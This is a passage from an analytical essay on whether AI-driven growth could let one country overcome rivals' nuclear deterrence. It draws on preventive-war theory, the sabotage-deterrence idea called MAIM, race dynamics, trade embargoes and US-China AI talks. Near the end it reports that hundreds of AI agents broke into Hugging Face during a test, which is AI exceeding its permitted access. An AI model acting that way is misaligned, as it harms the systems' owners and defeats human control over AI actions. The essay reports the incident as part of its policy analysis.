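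Defenders have simple answers to this as well. They can run several separate networks, some without digital technology, and arrange for retaliation to go ahead without orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may instruct the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leaders appeared to be dead. Such arrangements protect deterrence but create more ways for a war to start by accident.

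### Why almost certain is not enough

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in flight.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | Weapons that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

To stop 99.9 percent of a rival's weapons, an attacker could combine methods that are each less effective. If it destroyed 98 percent of the weapons before launch and its defences stopped 95 percent of the rest, only one in a thousand would get through. The best argument for taking Davidson's reply seriously is that the effects of moderate advances on several fronts multiply.

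But the chances are not really independent. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could mean missing most of an arsenal, and a trick that fooled the leader's AI in one place might fool it everywhere. The leader couldn't find this out beforehand, because it can't rehearse a strike on another country's entire nuclear force. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to risk losing several cities.

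Specialists disagree about whether an attacker must prevent all nuclear retaliation to gain an advantage. Most academics think that a strike which destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would still end in disaster for the United States, so destroying 90 percent is hardly better than destroying none. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a country able to limit its losses could make more believable threats. Strategists call this view damage limitation. If this view is right, the leading country would gain some leverage well before it could disarm any rival.

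Timing also matters, and Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives the leader new capabilities with how fast its rivals adapt. During parts of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became good at tracking them, although never good enough to destroy them all. Rivals might not notice a sudden improvement in how the leader analysed data it already collected. But they would see it filling an ocean with sensors or putting thousands of interceptors into orbit, and they could respond while it was still building.

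Some rivals are already expanding their forces. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the Pentagon as saying that China has a "large and growing arsenal" of nuclear and other weapons that can threaten Americans directly. Each new weapon makes the attacker's task harder, though Pimpale warns that a follower could lose this arms race if the leader's costs fell far enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive gradual progress in AI, but Lalwani said that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

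### Would moving industry into space help?

One reader of Davidson's essay argued that nuclear retaliation would stop mattering once most of the leader's industry was in space. If the United States produced 70 to 99 percent of world output and had spent 50 years expanding into space, a nuclear attack on its territory would leave most of its economy intact, and the survivors could destroy the attacker.

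Moving industry into space would not by itself free a country from nuclear deterrence. North Korea deters the United States by threatening its cities, not its factories, and those cities would still be on Earth unless most of the population had moved too. A government that cared mainly about its power and little about its people might accept the loss, but that would be because it was willing to sacrifice them, regardless of where its industry was.

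The move would also take time, during which the leader's launch sites, ground stations and nearby satellites would be vulnerable to attack. Several countries can already destroy satellites. The argument also depends on the leader having had decades to turn its lead into overwhelming output. That leaves unexplained how the leader would be safe during the years when its rivals had most reason to stop it.

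### Three degrees of dominance

Military dominance over countries without nuclear weapons is the most plausible result. Unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them, a leader with many times their output and weapons decades ahead of theirs could probably destroy their armed forces, as the American-led coalition did to Iraq's in 1991. Governing them would be harder. Winter-Levy points to the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology throughout. Those precedents might matter less if the leader had robot soldiers, because a government that lost few of its own people could sustain an occupation for much longer.

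A leader could also coerce nuclear-armed rivals within limits. It could withhold technology, shut them out of markets and win disputes over things they did not consider vital. Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, even attacks on nuclear forces. Moscow had said that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its strategic forces, but Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers anyway. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, so the case fits Winter-Levy's view that the side with more at stake will run greater risks. If a leader demanded a rival's territory or a change of government, the rival would have more at stake. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

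Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state is willing to fight a nuclear war over. If Russia's or China's share of world output fell to 1 percent and the leader claimed most of the solar system, that country could still keep its territory and government, but it would have almost no say in anything beyond its borders.

Complete domination in Bostrom's sense requires much more. A leading United States would have to be able to disarm eight other nuclear-armed states, or persuade them that it could, and an attack on one would alert the rest. Specialist judgements from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect such domination from a lead of months, or from a leader with only 60 or 70 percent of world output. It becomes plausible if the leader has nearly all of the world's output, weapons that cost a small fraction of its rivals', and enough time to build them in large numbers before its rivals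 adapt.

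## Would rivals let it happen?

A leader would need years to build weapons that could disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, and those rivals would have their best chance to stop it at the start. In his Forethought essay, Davidson sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force. The leader in his scenario breaks no international norm, so it gives them no obvious reason to attack. But governments have sometimes gone to war over what a rival might do once it had grown stronger.

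### Why a weakening country might attack first

A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that great-power war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger has nearly caught up with the dominant country, and he expected the challenger to start it. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin also traced such wars to uneven growth, but he thought the declining country might attack first, while it still had the advantage.

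If the United States led in AI, the country pulling ahead would already be the strongest. Organski thought peace was most secure when one country was far stronger than any challenger, so his theory implies that the situation would become fairly safe as its lead grew. Gilpin's reasoning suggests the danger would come earlier, while rivals could still hope to win.

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so they should usually be able to find a deal that each prefers to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail, according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a country growing stronger can't make a believable promise about how it will behave later.

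For example, suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 1 unit a year for the next ten years, and each side would lose 1 unit in a war, whoever wins. The follower has a 50 percent chance of winning today but only a 10 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 units to the follower. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the first year's unit in the meantime. After that, the follower can't credibly threaten to fight, because a 10 percent chance of winning the remaining 9 units is worth only 0.9 units, less than the 1 unit it would lose in the war. The leader would willingly promise to split the prize equally for all ten years, since 5 units is more than the 4 it could expect from a war now. But it would have no reason to keep the promise after the first year, so the follower does better to fight now.

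If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, the leader could keep the peace by giving up the first year's prize, because waiting would then be worth just over 4 units to the follower. If a war did more than 4 units of damage to each side, the follower would do better to accept its decline. Preventive war is therefore most tempting when power shifts quickly and war does little damage. AI could shift power quickly, but nuclear weapons make war extremely destructive.

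### Threatening sabotage instead of war

Followers might be able to stop a leader without a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading AI powers already deter one another from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. In their view, a country that tried to build superintelligence alone would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not start one.

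The argument requires sabotage to be fairly easy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rivals could escalate, starting with spying and then using hackers or coerced insiders to secretly corrupt the AI during training. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then missile strikes. A country could bury its data centres, but they would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage them before they opened.

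Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, 2025). One reason is that hidden sabotage is a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker avoid discovery. But a company that blames a failed run on a software bug will start again. Sabotage may also only delay a project, while nuclear retaliation could destroy a country. And a leader with much better AI might become better at both attack and defence, so the threat against it would weaken as its lead grew.

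The theory also covers only part of Davidson's scenario. The threat of sabotage is meant to stop a bid for superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues encourage countries to compete by making more chips and drones instead. If rivals tolerated the AI that a leader's factories needed, the leader could follow that advice and still outgrow them.

A fast-growing industrial economy is also a difficult target. In Davidson's example, the leader is 14 years ahead and its output doubles every two years. Destroying half of its industry would set it back by about two years, and destroying 90 percent would set it back by less than seven. Data centres would be a better target if the leader's robots couldn't work without them.

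### Does the danger of attack make a race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind a US race for superintelligence should oppose the race. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. The paper doesn't defend these assumptions.

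The United States is only in a race if China understands the stakes, and in that case China has reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. The United States might try to hide its project, but it would have to hide enormous data centres and their electricity use. China might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be too close to leave the United States any time for safety work. Good security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give China more reason to attack.

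Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative scoring, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

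That result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. A government confident of controlling superintelligence and surviving any attack might value winning at 9 points instead of 2. It would then hold back only if it thought the other side more likely than not to do the same. If it valued winning at more than 10, it would race whatever the other side did. Hendrycks and colleagues are much less hopeful about voluntary restraint, because armed forces want the capabilities that an agreement would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

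Katzke and Futerman think a country is less likely to gain a decisive advantage by pulling ahead gradually, which is closer to Davidson's scenario. They argue that its rivals would see the advantage coming and could intervene long before the country had it, and that the technology would spread in the meantime. This objection is strong if the leader needs decades, but it assumes that rivals would be willing to fight a country because it was gradually pulling ahead.

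### Would anyone attack a nuclear-armed leader?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, connect AI to older theories about uneven growth. They assume AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence and that one country might get there well before the others. Under those assumptions, a country that raced could still be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI.

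They see several ways a race could make war more likely. Armed forces would automate faster, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might lead some countries to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A country might also go to war because it feared falling behind for good, or both sides might fight because each expected to win. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they can't measure AI capabilities nearly as well. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems.

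Even so, Rendall and colleagues are unsure that anyone would start a preventive war. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Neither country seems likely to go to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also think an AI race would make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

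The history of the nuclear age partly supports their doubts. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Fearon offers some of the best criticism of the war scenario. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a country could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Lagging countries that believed this could expect to survive however far behind they fell, so they would have much less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

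Uneven growth doesn't always lead to war, either. The United States overtook Britain peacefully. Organski's explanation was that the Americans were broadly content with the international order Britain had built. Followers might similarly tolerate a leader they trusted but resist one they feared, even if both grew at the same rate.

### What followers could do without fighting

An embargo by rivals would hurt the leader most before it reached half of world output, because in Davidson's equation the larger side grows faster once trade stops, no matter who stops it. After an embargo, a leader with 60 percent of world output would grow one and a half times as fast as its rivals. By choosing the timing, the rivals might catch the leader before it had replaced its foreign suppliers, but they would also end the trade that had kept it from outgrowing them.

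Followers would have to act together, and they might not. At purchasing power parity, the advanced economies produce 39 percent of world output, while China, Russia and India produce about 31 percent. A trading bloc of those three countries would therefore grow more slowly than a bloc of advanced economies led by the United States. The remaining countries produce about 30 percent, so whichever bloc they joined would be the larger one. They could also profit by trading with both, and any follower that broke an embargo would earn money that the others had given up.

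A single country can withhold materials if it controls enough of the supply. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to American chip controls. Its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China then suspended the ban, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

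This weapon is strongest for gallium and weaker for antimony, since other countries mine almost two thirds of it. It also becomes less effective with use. American officials now urge other large economies to find suppliers outside China, and a leader could eventually build its own refineries. But a two-year delay would matter much more if the leader's economy could otherwise have doubled twice in that time.

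Followers could also invest more of their output, which can make up for having a smaller economy. People now consume most of what the world produces, so a government that could hold consumption down could invest much more. Investing more requires no allies and gives the leader little excuse to retaliate, but it works only if the follower has AI and robots about as good as the leader's. Trying to slow the leader may achieve less, since in Sytsma's simulations even strong restrictions on the leader's supplies usually failed once its technology was improving itself.

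### Would followers notice in time?

Followers would get little warning from output figures. In Davidson's example of two closed economies, the gap widens slowly for years and then very quickly at the end, and the smaller country gets richer throughout. If the two countries traded, the smaller one would get richer faster, and its exporters, workers and tax authorities would have reason to oppose ending that trade.

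The physical build-out would be much easier to see. Satellites can photograph data centres, power stations and mines, and followers could track the leader's purchases of machines and raw materials. They might still misjudge what the build-out meant, because they would be building the same kinds of things themselves.

A government that loses ground gradually also has no obvious moment to act. If a leader with a quarter of world output grew ten percentage points a year faster than the others, its share would reach about 27 percent after one year and 50 percent after 11 years. No single year's change would look like a reason for war. If it grew 30 points faster, its share would reach 31 percent after one year and 50 percent in less than four, which would be harder to ignore.

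Rivals would get their clearest warning when the leader started refusing profitable trades, which Davidson expects it would have to do. But if the leader didn't start until it produced more than half of world output, an embargo by rivals would already have lost most of its effect.

### Could the leader remove the motive for an attack?

A leader that became a hundred times richer could afford to share its gains. Suppose it starts with 25 units of output and the rest of the world with 75, and its output grows to 2,500 while theirs stays the same. It could then double their income by giving away 3 percent of its output. But a promise to do so has the weakness Fearon described, since the leader could stop paying once the others could no longer hurt it.

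Followers would be more secure if the leader gave them something now that it couldn't easily take back, such as chips, factories on their own territory or a copy of the best AI. That would also help them catch up, so a leader that wanted to dominate would refuse. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day let countries make binding commitments, which would solve the problem directly if it worked.

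A joint project would give its members access to the same AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare proposals for an international AI laboratory to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Even with the same AI, members would still have unequal numbers of factories, so one might outgrow the rest.

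Governments could instead agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence projects. They rely on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can tell weapons from civilian technology and the technology is not yet widely used in the economy. A superintelligence project could meet both conditions, but economic growth meets neither, because the AI and robots that made a leader dominant would be doing civilian work in every industry. Katzke and Futerman also expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

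A treaty may not last even if inspectors can verify compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues take the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model, because it kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles. But the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

The American and Chinese governments have so far talked mainly about accidents and misuse. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for warning each other about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).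 As of 26 November, there was no public report that the round had taken place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

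Meanwhile, the two countries kept competing over chips. Days before the summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures.

A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could still help prevent a war that neither side wanted. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. If they had shut down a Chinese power station instead, Beijing might have mistaken this for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents,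 then agree on which ones to disclose to each other.

Nothing announced so far would limit either country's growth or share the gains from it. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. If China stopped believing that, it would have more reason to seek limits but less to offer in return.
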